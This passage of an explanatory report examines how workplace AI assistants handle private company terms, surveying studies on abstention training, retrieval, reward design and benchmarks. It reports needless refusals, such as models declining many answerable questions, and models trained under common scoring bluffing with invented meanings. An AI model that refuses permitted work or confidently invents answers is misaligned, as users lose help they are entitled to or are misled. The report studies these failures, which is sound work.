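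| Which documents do I bring? | One message, but no official list | "I found no list. Someone in pricing wrote that most people bring last year's rate sheet." | Stating that the rate sheet is required, or inventing a list to fit "key liability and risk" |

The assistant should add that it found no definition of KLR and that the pricing team could confirm the documents. It should also mark the first answer as general knowledge, in case the company uses "bill of lading" differently. A system that judged the question as a whole would probably rate the passages insufficient and might withhold two answers the employee could have used.

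### When strict instructions cause needless abstention

An instruction to answer only from company records could well make an assistant decline the question about the bill of lading. Fasolino gave Llama 3.1 8B three true but irrelevant passages and told it to answer only from them or reply "Not enough information". It answered none of the 147 questions. It answered 83.7% correctly with no passages and 77.6% with ordinary retrieval. Evidently the model could have answered most of the questions correctly but declined because of the instruction.

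Fasolino notes that the comparison isn't exact. The model was told to answer only from the passages when it had them, but to use its own knowledge when it had none. The 147 runs also cover only 37 distinct questions, all put to one small model.

The questions covered well-known subjects, such as which team Colin Kaepernick played for. Fasolino didn't test facts outside the model's training, for which abstaining would have been right. The instruction that suppresses a correct answer about Kaepernick would also prevent an invented answer about KLR.

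Thakur and colleagues saw a similar drawback when a strict prompt borrowed from another benchmark made models decline many questions they could have answered. Mohammadi's added sentence seemed to do much less harm, but that study couldn't have detected this drawback because it counted even true statements as failures if they came from the model's training rather than the supplied material.

A more flexible instruction would tell the assistant to use company records for the company's terms, people and policies, to use general knowledge for everything else, and to show which it used. This should work for KLR and bills of lading. It is riskier for "Trademarks", because the model may rely on general knowledge for the word's meaning. For contracts, where a wrong reading can be expensive, the strict instruction may be better even if the assistant declines to answer more often. Developers can also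 train models to make the distinction, as *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (2026) does with matched passages that do and don't support the answer.

### When another search helps

If a search finds no definition, the assistant can try again. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when models search more than they need to. It used 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable because the answer was unknown, the question rested on a false premise, or the question left out necessary details.

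Across nine models, access to search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered correct abstention on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. Abstention was rarest on questions with missing details, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state. On these questions, it fell from 27.7% to 22.0%. A question about KLR has the same problem if two departments use the term differently. More searching may reveal both meanings, but only the employee who asked knows which one they intended.

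The researchers also varied the number of searches that OpenAI's o4-mini could make. Its accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving after about seven searches. It abstained on 52.3% of unanswerable questions when it could not search, and on 46.3% when it could make up to 19 searches.

The content of the retrieved documents mattered more than their number. Models abstained on only 16–20% of unanswerable questions when every document seemed to support an answer, but on 89–99% when every document indicated that the question had no answer. The two rates come from different sets of questions, so the documents may not account for the whole gap. Adding documents of the second kind to the collection raised abstention by only 3.6 points on average. Xie and colleagues suggest that the new documents may have ranked too low in the search results or been outnumbered by misleading ones.

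A company dictionary could avoid the ranking problem by returning an explicit message such as "No entry for KLR", as Golden-Retriever does. These studies don't test whether models would heed that message if it appeared among a dozen emails mentioning KLR.

In the Minecraft experiment, one search greatly improved abstention, but allowing up to two more rounds lowered it from 56.4% to 46.4%. Those extra rounds raised accuracy on answerable questions only from 68.5% to 69.3%. For example, when asked about a creature called a Sulfur Cube, GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained after one search, but after further searches it answered using a passage about Magma Cubes.

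Whether extra searches are worthwhile depends on how many questions still have answers to find. The earlier scoring scheme gave 1 point for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Suppose ten of 100 questions have no answer. Based on the Minecraft figures, the extra rounds would add about 0.7 right answers, which would gain at most 2.9 points if each replaced a wrong one. The assistant would also fail to abstain about one more time and lose 3 points, so the two roughly cancel out. If more than ten questions had no answer, the extra rounds would do more harm than good.

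But the first Minecraft search had already returned the intended passage for 91% of the answerable questions. Further searches can help much more when the first one often misses, as keyword search did with reworded questions about Redwood Inference. They are especially useful if the assistant has a new lead, such as KLR's full name. Without one, repeating a similar search is more likely to return more messages that mention KLR without defining it.

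Instructions can limit the harm. Xie and colleagues tried telling models they could abstain, showing them examples of abstaining, and having them judge whether a question was answerable before replying. On average, these prompts raised correct abstention by 11.5 points and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by about 1.6 points. Under the same scoring scheme, the prompts improve the overall score even if only one question in ten has no answer.

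## Training a model to admit that it lacks a meaning

An instruction to abstain helps only where someone has written it, and a strict one can suppress correct answers. Some developers therefore try to train the model to admit, without a reminder, when it doesn't know what a term means, and to answer normally otherwise. To succeed, they have to change how they score the model's answers.

### Why ordinary training rewards guessing

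Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for any other reply. Kalai and colleagues point out that "I don't know" then scores the same as a wrong answer, so guessing never lowers the score. They checked ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". If an assistant has a 1% chance of correctly guessing that KLR means "key lane renewal", guessing earns 0.01 points on average, while abstaining or asking the user what KLR means earns 0. Access to search doesn't change the incentive, because when the search fails, a wrong guess still scores no worse than "I don't know".

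Reinforcement learning often uses the same rule, so a model that bluffs will collect more reward than an equally knowledgeable one that doesn't.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question's instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. This reverses the earlier rule for when to answer, so that the threshold sets the penalty. Answering scores higher on average than abstaining exactly when the answer's chance of being right is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The paper gives 2, which is the penalty for a threshold of two-thirds.) An answer that is 80% likely to be right is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so the model should give it.

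They want this rule added to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence while a dozen leaderboards reward confident guesses.

The proposal fits KLR better than it fits "Trademarks", because it counts a reply as an error only if the prompt and reply alone show the mistake. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about cellphones. They leave such hidden context to future work. A model makes the same kind of mistake if it reads only the reporting clause and applies the usual meaning of "Trademarks".

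### Teaching by example

The simplest way to train a model to abstain is to show it examples of abstaining. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer every question in a training set once. They put the questions it answered correctly in a "certain" set and the rest in an "uncertain" set. They then fine-tuned the model on all the questions with their correct answers, adding "I am sure" to the first set and "I am unsure" to the second. In a variant, they replaced the answers in the uncertain set with expressions of uncertainty.

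The evaluation measured how well the model's confidence ranked its right answers above its wrong ones. On subjects covered in training, R-Tuning scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning in all six comparisons, though often by less than a point. On new subjects, it scored higher in four of six, with the clearest gains in the largest model (13 billion parameters).

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation of what such training teaches. When a training example asks for something the model never learned, the model can't connect the question to its answer, but it can still reduce its average error by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions tend to look like. The paper calls the resulting answer a "blind guess" because it doesn't depend on the question, and argues that the model falls back on it whenever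 a new question is unfamiliar.

In one experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions and arranged the data so that the right answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's predictions drifted toward half B and half C, whatever the correct letter was. In another, they trained three versions on trivia:

- When every question had its true answer, the model gave more and more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar.
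- When the unfamiliar questions had "I don't know" as their answer, the model abstained more as familiarity fell.
- When the same number of "I don't know" labels went to questions at random, the model abstained at about the same rate on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

Even when "I don't know" labels are well placed, a model can learn to give that reply to anything that seems unfamiliar, and may then refuse questions it could have answered. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *TruthRL*. They sampled 256 answers to each training question, marked a question as unknown if none was right, and trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer "I don't know" to those questions. Across four benchmarks without retrieval, wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 11.3%, but right answers also fell, from 22.7% to 9.8%.

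The blind-guess account also suggests a risk in fine-tuning a model on a company's glossary. If the training data contain 500 unfamiliar codes, each with a confident definition, the model learns to answer unfamiliar codes that way and may well make up a definition for a code it wasn't taught. Including some codes with the reply "I have no definition for that" should help. Kang and colleagues didn't test glossaries, so both the risk and the remedy are predictions.

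### Separating memory from retrieval

A workplace assistant can find an answer in its memory, meaning what it learned in training, or in the passages that a search returns. In *ERA*, Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026) train a model to handle both sources. They count an answer as in memory only if the model gets it right in all ten attempts without passages. They have GPT-4o compare the passages with the answer key to decide whether the passages hold the answer. The answer can be only in memory, only in the passages, in both or in neither, and each of these four cases has a preferred response and one or more rejected ones. The examples below apply their scheme to the freight company.

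| Where the answer is | Example | Preferred response | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and passages | "What is a bill of lading?", with a handbook page that explains it | The correct explanation | "I don't know" |
| Memory only | The same question, with unrelated emails | The correct explanation | An explanation distorted by the emails; "I don't know" |
| Passages only | "What does KLR stand for?", with the glossary entry | "Key lane renewal" | "Key liability and risk"; "I don't know" |
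| Neither | The same question, with messages that mention KLR but don't explain it | "I don't know" | "Key liability and risk"; a meaning pieced together from the messages; "key lane renewal" |

In the last row, Shin and colleagues include the correct answer among the rejected responses so that the model isn't rewarded for a lucky guess.

Training then makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected ones. ERA gives extra weight to examples in which memory and passages disagree. Two small additions to the model estimate how strongly the evidence supports an answer, one from the question alone and one from the question with its passages. Each divides a total of 1 among support, lack of support and uncertainty. The weight is:

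conflict = (support from memory × lack of support from passages) + (lack of support from memory × support from passages)

weight = 1 + conflict × (1 − uncertainty about the passages)

Suppose that, from memory, the KLR question gets 0.1 for support and 0.7 for lack of support. With the glossary entry, it gets 0.8 and 0.1, which leaves 0.1 for uncertainty. The conflict is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.57, and the example counts about one and a half times as much as one without conflict. The extra weight shrinks if the passages are doubtful.

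Shin and colleagues trained and tested two models on questions from three public datasets. The table compares ERA with Divide-Then-Align (DTA), an earlier method that also sorts questions by memory and retrieval.

| Measure | Qwen3-8B, DTA | Qwen3-8B, ERA | Llama 3.1 8B, DTA | Llama 3.1 8B, ERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers to answerable questions | 43.6% | 62.2% | 49.0% | 53.7% |
| Right answers when only the passages held the answer | 31.9% | 45.4% | 32.2% | 36.7% |
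| Unanswerable questions on which the model abstained | 47.6% | 40.8% | 59.6% | 75.9% |
| Share of abstentions that were justified | 56.6% | 71.5% | 48.1% | 50.6% |
| Overall score, from 0 to 1 | 0.465 | 0.545 | 0.524 | 0.604 |

ERA has the better overall score with both models, but its weaknesses fall on the cases that matter most for private terms. The Qwen model still answered 59% of the questions it should have declined. With Llama, about half of all abstentions were needless. And when only the passages held the answer, as with a KLR glossary entry, both models were right less than half the time. (Shin and colleagues graded by matching words, which may miss some correct answers.)

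They also tested the models on questions about events listed on Wikipedia's pages for the years 2010 to 2025. With Qwen, ERA about doubled DTA's score for answering, because DTA had learned to abstain on almost anything new.

ERA's "memory only" case rewards the model for using what it already knows when the passages don't help. This is right for "bill of lading", but for a redefined word like "Trademarks", it could encourage the model to wrongly apply the usual meaning when the search has missed Exhibit A.

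### Rewarding truthful and calibrated answers

Reinforcement learning needs no examples of the ideal reply, only a way to score the model's own attempts. Wei and colleagues' method, TruthRL, scores a right answer 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. For each question, it samples a group of replies and compares each score with the group's average. Abstaining is therefore rewarded more than inventing a meaning, and a right answer is rewarded most. Wei and colleagues found that a reward that treats abstentions and wrong answers as equally bad soon drove abstention close to zero.

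The same Qwen2.5-7B model that lost more than half of its right answers under R-Tuning did better with TruthRL. Without retrieval, it answered 18.6% of questions correctly and 12.9% wrongly, compared with 28.6% and 70.6% when trained for correctness alone. With retrieval, the figures were 37.6% and 14.6% with TruthRL, and 47.9% and 50.1% with training for correctness alone. In both settings, teaching the model to abstain reduced its correct answers by about ten percentage points. Some of those answers would have been lucky guesses, but they would still have been correct answers for the user.

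TruthRL's scores imply a fixed confidence threshold for answering. *TIAR* (2026) shows that an answer with probability p of being correct earns 2p − 1 on average, so the model should abstain whenever it is less than 50% sure. That threshold is too low for a company where a wrong form causes a week's delay. *TIAR* proposes making the reward for abstaining depend on the question, from 1 when all of the model's attempts fail to −1 when they all succeed.

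Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, use a similar idea for assistants that read retrieved passages. Their reward for an answer is:

±1 − 0.5 × (confidence − correctness)²

The first term is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Confidence is the average probability the model gave to the words it wrote, and correctness is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer at 90% confidence scores about −1.41, and one at 20% scores −1.02. The reward for abstaining depends on the model's other replies to the same question. If five sampled answers are all wrong, an abstention scores about 0.48, and if all five are right, it scores about −0.48.

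The paper's averages for Llama 3 8B on three datasets can be converted into shares of all questions:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only a prompt that permits abstention | 32.9% | 30.7% | 36.5% |
| R-Tuning | 30.5% | 16.1% | 53.4% |
| Reward for right answers only | 53.8% | 46.1% | 0.1% |
| TruthRL | 42.2% | 20.3% | 37.5% |
| CalibraRL | 36.0% | 14.2% | 49.8% |

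CalibraRL made the fewest mistakes, but its rate of correct answers was 6 points lower than TruthRL's and 18 points lower than that of the model that always answers. Which model is best depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good a right one does. If the harm is a fifth as large as the good, the model that always answers is best. If they are equal, TruthRL and CalibraRL perform about equally well. If the harm is three times as large, CalibraRL is the best of the five, but it would still score below zero, so a program that declined every question would do better.

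A different approach is to have the model report its confidence and reward it for being accurate about that. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use this reward:

correctness − (stated confidence − correctness)²

A wrong answer scores −0.81 if stated with 90% confidence and −0.01 if stated with 10% confidence. Under this scoring, the best strategy is provably to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true chance of being right.

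Their training data resemble the results of a search that misses a definition. They took 20,000 questions that each require information from two paragraphs, mixed those paragraphs with irrelevant ones, and removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model's stated confidence was off by 37 percentage points on average. With the new reward, the error was 3 points and accuracy was almost the same (62.1%, compared with 63.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning). On six other datasets, the error was 21 points with the new reward, 46 with ordinary reinforcement learning, and 40 before training.

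But the trained model's confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.69, even on the kind of question it had practiced. So although the model was well calibrated on average, it wasn't good at picking out the questions it got wrong, which the KLR question requires.

### Making a model follow a stated threshold

A company might want an assistant that reads contracts to answer only when it is 95% certain, and one that drafts agendas to answer when it is 50% certain. Stating the threshold, as Kalai and colleagues propose, would let one model serve both. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an early attempt to train this, put the threshold and the penalty into the prompt of each math problem, but the model's rate of wrong answers hardly changed with the threshold.

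*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces this failure to a routine training step. The software subtracts the group's average score from each reply's score, then divides by the spread of scores within the group. In a group with two wrong answers and two abstentions, for example, abstentions score 0. At a threshold of 50%, wrong answers score −1, the average is −0.5, and the spread is 0.5, so wrong answers end up at −1 and abstentions at +1. At 90%, wrong answers score −9, the average is −4.5, and the spread is 4.5, so the model gets the same signal of −1 and +1 even though the penalty is nine times larger. Most groups contained only one or two kinds of outcome, so the threshold almost never had an effect.

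He and colleagues leave out the division. High thresholds would then dominate the training, so they gradually scale down the rewards for high thresholds. As the stated threshold rose from 10% to 90%, their 4-billion-parameter model went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to abstaining on about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The earlier method's results barely changed with the threshold.

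The exception, SimpleQA, is the result that matters for private terms. On this set of questions about obscure facts, the larger of their two models could answer only about 8% correctly. It abstained more after training, but the accuracy of the answers it gave fell short of the stated threshold by an average of 37 percentage points. Ordinary reinforcement learning did no worse on that measure. Competition mathematics showed no shortfall. He and colleagues suggest that confidence targets help less when errors come from missing facts. A model can apparently learn to judge whether its reasoning about a math problem went well, but it has less to go on when it lacks a fact. The meaning of an unknown codename is also a missing fact, though the codename's odd appearance may make the gap easier to spot than a missing date.

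### From public facts to private terms

Nearly all of this training uses public questions, and what a model learns on one set of them doesn't reliably carry over to another. When Zhang and colleagues trained CalibraRL on trivia and tested it on questions that require combining several documents, it gave slightly more wrong answers than right ones. Questions about private terms differ even more from the training questions, though how much more depends on the kind of term.

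Models can probably be trained to admit that they don't know opaque codes. R-Tuning, TruthRL and ERA all use a model's wrong answers to identify what it doesn't know. A model will get KLR wrong every time, so any of these methods would correctly label it as unknown. Some evidence also suggests that a model can learn where its knowledge ends if the boundary is sharp. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a model trained entirely on software-generated text about a chosen set of topics. It abstained on 67% of questions about people and things outside that set and on 20% of questions about those inside it. A comparison model trained on web text abstained on only 7% of the questions about those outside the set, although it did know many of them. Here too, familiar names made a difference, as the model trained on generated text abstained less when the name of an outside person or thing happened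 to occur in its training text.

Redefined words are harder to handle because the training labels go wrong. If the answer key follows the usual meaning of "Trademarks", the model gets the question right and the software labels it "known". Another version of R-Tuning, which needs no answer key, samples ten answers to each question and labels the half of the questions with the most consistent answers as certain. In Wu and Xiao's tests, 41% of one model's errors were the same in all ten samples, so many of those questions would count as certain, and training would reinforce the mistakes.

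Suppose instead that the answer key follows the contract. The model gets the question wrong, so the question is correctly labeled "I don't know". But it looks just like thousands of others in which "trademark" has its usual meaning and the usual answer is right. Unless something in the text distinguishes them, the label is effectively random, and the model might start to abstain on a fixed share of questions about common words, as in Kang and colleagues' experiment with random labels. Sometimes there is a useful cue, such as a capital letter or the fact that the text comes from a contract, and training could teach the model to act on it.

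Another difficulty with reinforcement learning is that it can only reward replies the model produces. If a model never asks "Does the agreement define Trademarks?", training can't reward it for asking. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which got inconclusive results from reinforcement learning on short factual questions, notes that if every sampled reply is an answer, the penalty for errors doesn't affect how the replies compare.

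Developers could first show the model examples of abstaining, but the evidence for this is mixed. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that supervised examples can improve abstention if developers apply them carefully. However, starting CalibraRL from R-Tuning made it less accurate with both models tested.

The closest existing training data come from *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models. Its abstention data include questions that are ambiguous or make sense only with a particular source, and the correct reply to those is "I don't know". Questions are labeled this way because they leave out needed context, not because a model failed to answer them. That principle is also right for words an organization has redefined. However, the questions come from public sources and are not specifically about terms with local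 definitions.

### Training on invented organizations

Invented companies could supply what public questions lack, since whoever writes the company decides what each word means and where its definition appears. Wu and Xiao built their made-up vocabulary this way for testing, and the same method could produce training data. A developer would first choose a vocabulary for each company, with some opaque codes, some redefined words and some ordinary words in their usual sense. Software would then write the company's documents and a set of questions, each in several versions that differ only in what the model receives. For the distribution agreement, the versions might look like this:

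| What the model receives | Question | Preferred reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reporting clause and the Exhibit A definition | Must we report a similar name? | "No, that name isn't on the list in Exhibit A." | "Yes"; a request for the definition |
| The reporting clause only | The same | "It depends on how the agreement defines 'Trademarks'. Do you have the definition?" | "Yes"; "No" |
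| The clause and a definition that matches the usual meaning | The same | "Yes." | A request for the definition |
| The reporting clause only | Whom do we report misuse to? | "The manufacturer." | A request for the definition |

The model learns from the first two rows that the missing definition matters, and from the last two not to ask about every word. A term's meaning should also vary from company to company, so that the model can't memorize it.

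A developer would need to choose carefully how often words have special meanings in the training cases. In the earlier scoring example, answering scored higher than asking only if the answer was at least 92.5% likely to be right. If words in the companies used in training had special meanings more than 7.5% of the time, a model trained on that scheme would learn to ask about them. That might suit contracts, but in a company where only one use in a hundred is special, the same model would ask needlessly about ordinary words. The share of redefined words in real workplaces is unknown, so the developer would have to estimate it from an organization's own documents.

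The reward would also have to depend on the whole reply. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies in which models had declined to explain a nonexistent term, and found that 17% still contained false information about something related. If any reply that includes "I don't know" were rewarded, an assistant could admit that it can't define KLR, describe an imaginary review process, and still earn the reward.

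No one seems to have published an attempt to train a model this way, although most of the pieces exist. *AgentMercury* (2026) trains agents with reinforcement learning on 43,300 tasks in 4,326 invented companies. Its automatic checks cover the companies' records, such as whether a field has the right value, so they wouldn't reward an agent for asking what a word means. *SynthCorp* (2026) simulates a company's data, with a log for verifying answers, and lists training as a future use. *RECTIFY* (2026) includes unanswerable questions about ten fictional companies, but uses them to diagnose faults in RAG systems. *WinSyn* (2026) generates company email but leaves out company-specific jargon.

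*KARL* (2026) trains a search agent on questions that software writes from a collection of documents. It follows the common practice of discarding questions that almost no attempt solves, because they teach the agent little about finding answers. This would also remove questions that depend on a missing definition. Anyone who adapts such a system to private terms would have to keep those questions and reward the agent for admitting that it lacks the meaning.

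In a small first experiment, a developer could let a model ask for definitions when it answers Wu and Xiao's made-up-vocabulary questions. The developer could train it on the trading desk questions, then test whether it asks about the restaurant group's redefined words but not the ordinary ones.

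## Testing whether an assistant responds appropriately

A company that has trained or instructed its assistant to ask about missing definitions needs to know whether the assistant does. An ordinary accuracy test can't show this, because the right response to a question about KLR depends on what the records contain.

### What a fair test needs

The terms in the test must have meanings that the model can't have learned in training. A test writer can invent the terms or take them from an unpublished glossary. For a redefined word, only the meaning has to be new. To check a code or acronym, the writer can ask the model ten times what it means, without documents or search. If the model gives the right meaning more than once or twice, the meaning has leaked into public text or is easy to guess, and the writer should replace the term.

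As with training data from invented companies, each question should come in versions that differ only in what the records contain. For a pricing analyst who asks "Which forms do I need before a KLR review?", they might be:

| What the records contain | Appropriate response | Failure that this version detects |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing's glossary entry and its list of forms | The forms for a key lane renewal | Needless abstention |
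| Messages that mention KLR reviews, with no definition or list | A question about KLR, or an abstention that names it | An invented meaning |
| Only the legal department's entry, "key litigation register", with its own forms | A question, or a warning that the entry is legal's and may not apply | Use of the wrong team's definition |

The misleading version is the hardest to write fairly. A model can't check a false definition of KLR against prior knowledge, so the records must contain a clue that the definition is wrong, such as a date or a department's name. Without that clue, an experienced employee would be misled too.

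The test also needs controls: ordinary terms used in their usual sense, such as "bill of lading". Without them, an assistant that asked about every term would get a perfect score.

Finally, the assistant must be free to answer, ask, search or abstain, which makes the test harder to run. If the assistant asks what KLR stands for, something has to reply. A script can play the user, working from a note on what that user knows. In some conversations the user supplies the meaning, and in others they say they saw the term in a memo and don't know it either. The grader then judges how the conversation ends and counts the assistant's questions. The software should also record every search, so that a reviewer can tell whether a search failed or the assistant never ran one.

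An assistant can pass the version of a question that includes the right definition by always answering, or the matched version without it by always abstaining. To pass both, it must distinguish between them, so the share of terms on which it passes every version is a stricter and more informative score than its average over all the questions.

### Invented companies with the evidence removed

None of the main existing tests meets all these conditions. EnterpriseRAG-Bench and HERB include unanswerable questions about simulated companies, but neither isolates private terms.

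Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) wrote 54 questions about fictional companies, products and people for *LIT-RAGBench* and gave each at least eight passages. Some passages held the answer, and others shared keywords with the question but didn't help answer it. They then removed the useful passages to make 54 matching unanswerable versions. Three more questions have contradictory passages and another three have passages that break off partway, for a total of 114. The questions are in Japanese, with an English translation.

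The prompt told models to answer from the passages and to say so if they couldn't. The table shows English results for five of the 15 models. The first column averages four skills, such as reading tables and combining sources.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Accuracy on questions that called for abstention | Needless abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.0% | 96.7% | 37.0% |
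| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 93.3% | 9.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.0% | 88.3% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 84.1% | 86.7% | 1.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.6% | 83.3% | 22.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4 was the best at abstaining when it should, but it also declined 20 of the 54 answerable questions. In Japanese it declined only 8 of the same 54, so a company should test its assistant in the language its staff use. Caution only partly explains the differences between models, because GPT-5 abstained almost as reliably as Claude but declined a quarter as many answerable questions, while Llama did badly on both measures.

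These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is out of date. The test also doesn't let models search or discuss the question with a user. The names are fictional, but the questions don't specifically test ordinary words with private definitions. However, when a passage broke off and general knowledge could fill the gap, models often invented the rest. This resembles applying the usual meaning of "Trademarks" when Exhibit A is missing, but the evidence comes from only three questions.

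### Passages altered in 176 ways

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) used language models to alter public questions and passages in 176 ways. It started with questions that leading models had already answered well, so that later failures would come from the alterations. The alterations fall into six groups: ambiguity, contradiction, missing information, false premises, the wrong level of detail, and requests for opinions or predictions.

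In one example, "When did the East India Company take control of India?" became "When did the company take control of India?", and the passage gained a sentence about the Dutch East India Company.

Each group of alterations comes in three strengths. The mildest leaves the question answerable, so a model should still answer. These cases are controls, and some models failed them by refusing financial questions about "banks" even though the context made the meaning clear. At the two stronger levels, the model should refuse and give a code for the reason.

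The study tested more than 30 models on 1,600 cases with short answers from a single document and 1,506 that required several documents. On the single-document cases, Claude 4 Sonnet scored highest at refusing with the right reason, at 73.0%. With several documents, its score fell to 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached 47.4%. Letting Claude reason more raised its score by less than one point.

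Muhamed and colleagues treat refusing when appropriate and identifying the reason as separate skills. GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the single-document questions it should have refused, but it also refused more than 60% of the answerable questions. When it refused, it gave the right reason 54.1% of the time.

Models used "missing information" as a catch-all reason. When a single-document question required more detail than the passage contained, they gave that reason 82% of the time and the correct one 8% of the time. On ambiguous questions, they answered half the time and recognized the ambiguity less than a third of the time. If KLR has two meanings, an assistant that replies "I don't have that information" sends the employee looking for a document, when asking about their department would have resolved the ambiguity.

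These models are also from 2025 or earlier. The questions are about public facts, so a model may already know an answer that the altered passages no longer support. The method may stay useful after the scores are out of date, because software makes the alterations and researchers can produce a new test once models have trained on the old one.

### Twenty datasets together

AbstentionBench is broader, with 20 datasets of questions that are unanswerable or omit necessary information. Muhamed and colleagues say it helped establish that even leading models struggle to refuse when they should. On Stanford AIMS Lab's *AbstentionBench* page, the average scores of 23 models range from 0.486 to 0.813, where 1 is perfect. The scores are based on precision, the share of a model's abstentions that were justified, and recall, the share of questions requiring abstention on which the model abstained.

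The averages are hard to use for choosing an assistant. The listing identifies models by codes instead of names. About 12% of the combinations of model and test are missing, so two models' averages may not cover the same questions. The listing also omits individual answers, so readers cannot check whether an abstention gave the user anything useful.

### How often leading models guess

More recent figures come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's test of factual recall on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A software agent writes the questions from authoritative published sources. The models receive no documents or tools and are told in the prompt to answer only if they are confident. Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 1.1 in October, after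 removing questions that had become too easy or were already public. It has 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model failed to answer correctly. The October figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the November ones from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

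| Model and effort setting | Published in 2026 | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | October 28 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | October 28 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | October 28 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra, max | October 28 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, max | November 17 | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, max | November 17 | 59% |

Artificial Analysis also gives each model a net score, the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. Claude Opus 5.5's net score of 48 and its 50% rate imply that it answered about 65% of all questions correctly and 17% wrongly, so a 50% rate doesn't mean that half of a model's answers are wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% correctly and about 5% wrongly. Claude answered more questions correctly, but Gemini declined to answer a much larger share of the questions it didn't get right.

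The rate can also rise without any increase in wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 20, for a rate of 50%. If its successor correctly answers ten of the questions the first model abstained on and the other results stay the same, it has 70 right, 20 wrong and 10 abstentions, and the rate rises to 67%. The rise from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra therefore doesn't by itself show that the newer model makes more mistakes.

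Even so, the wide range among leading models, from 4% to 59%, suggests that a company's choice of model could matter a great deal when a question depends on an opaque code. A model that doesn't know what the code means can only guess or leave the question unanswered. But the test covers public facts, and a model that declines to name an obscure court case may still assume that "Trademarks" has its usual meaning. The test also excludes ambiguous questions and counts a request for more context as "not attempted", the same as "I don't know".

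### Why false answers and needless abstentions both matter

Suppose the freight company tests two assistants on 100 questions. Forty are about public matters, 30 about private terms that the company's documents explain, and 30 about private terms that no document explains. Assistant A answers every question in the first two groups. Assistant B makes no mistakes but abstains often.

| Result | Assistant A | Assistant B |
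|---|---|---|
| Public questions answered correctly (of 40) | 38 | 30 |
| Documented private questions answered correctly (of 30) | 27 | 15 |
| Abstentions on undocumented private questions (of 30) | 6 | 30 |
| Total appropriate responses | 71 | 75 |
| False answers | 29 | 0 |
| Needless abstentions | 0 | 25 |

The totals are close, but they leave out most of what an employee would notice. Assistant A invents 24 answers about undocumented terms and makes 5 other mistakes. Assistant B never misleads anyone, but it declines to answer 25 questions that it could have answered, including half of the questions about terms that the company's documents explain.

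Reporting only false answers would make B look flawless, along with any program that replied "I don't know" to everything. On Artificial Analysis's formula, A has a hallucination rate of 29/35, or 83%, while B and such a program both have 0%. Reporting only needless abstentions would favor A, along with any program that never abstained. Published rankings have this problem too. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that abstained on every question would have placed fourth of 36 on their net score in 2025. Artificial Analysis explains that its overall index now counts accuracy and the hallucination rate separately.

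The total also depends on the mix of questions. If the test had 60 public questions, 30 documented private ones and 10 undocumented ones, and each assistant kept its own rate for each group, A would win 86 to 70. A company should therefore report each group separately and base any total on the mix of questions its staff ask.

Under the earlier scoring scheme, A scores 65 − 29c and B scores 45, where c is the relative harm of a wrong answer. A is better when c is below about 0.69, but if c is 3, A scores −22. The company might therefore reasonably choose A for finding old presentations and B for reading contracts.

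### Grading an abstention

The example treats every abstention on an undocumented term as appropriate, but some are much more useful than others. A grader can check whether the reply names the unknown term and offers a workable next step. The reply must also avoid inventing a meaning for the term.

| Reply to the KLR question when no definition exists | Names the term | Useful next step | Grade |
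|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that." | No | No | Poor abstention |
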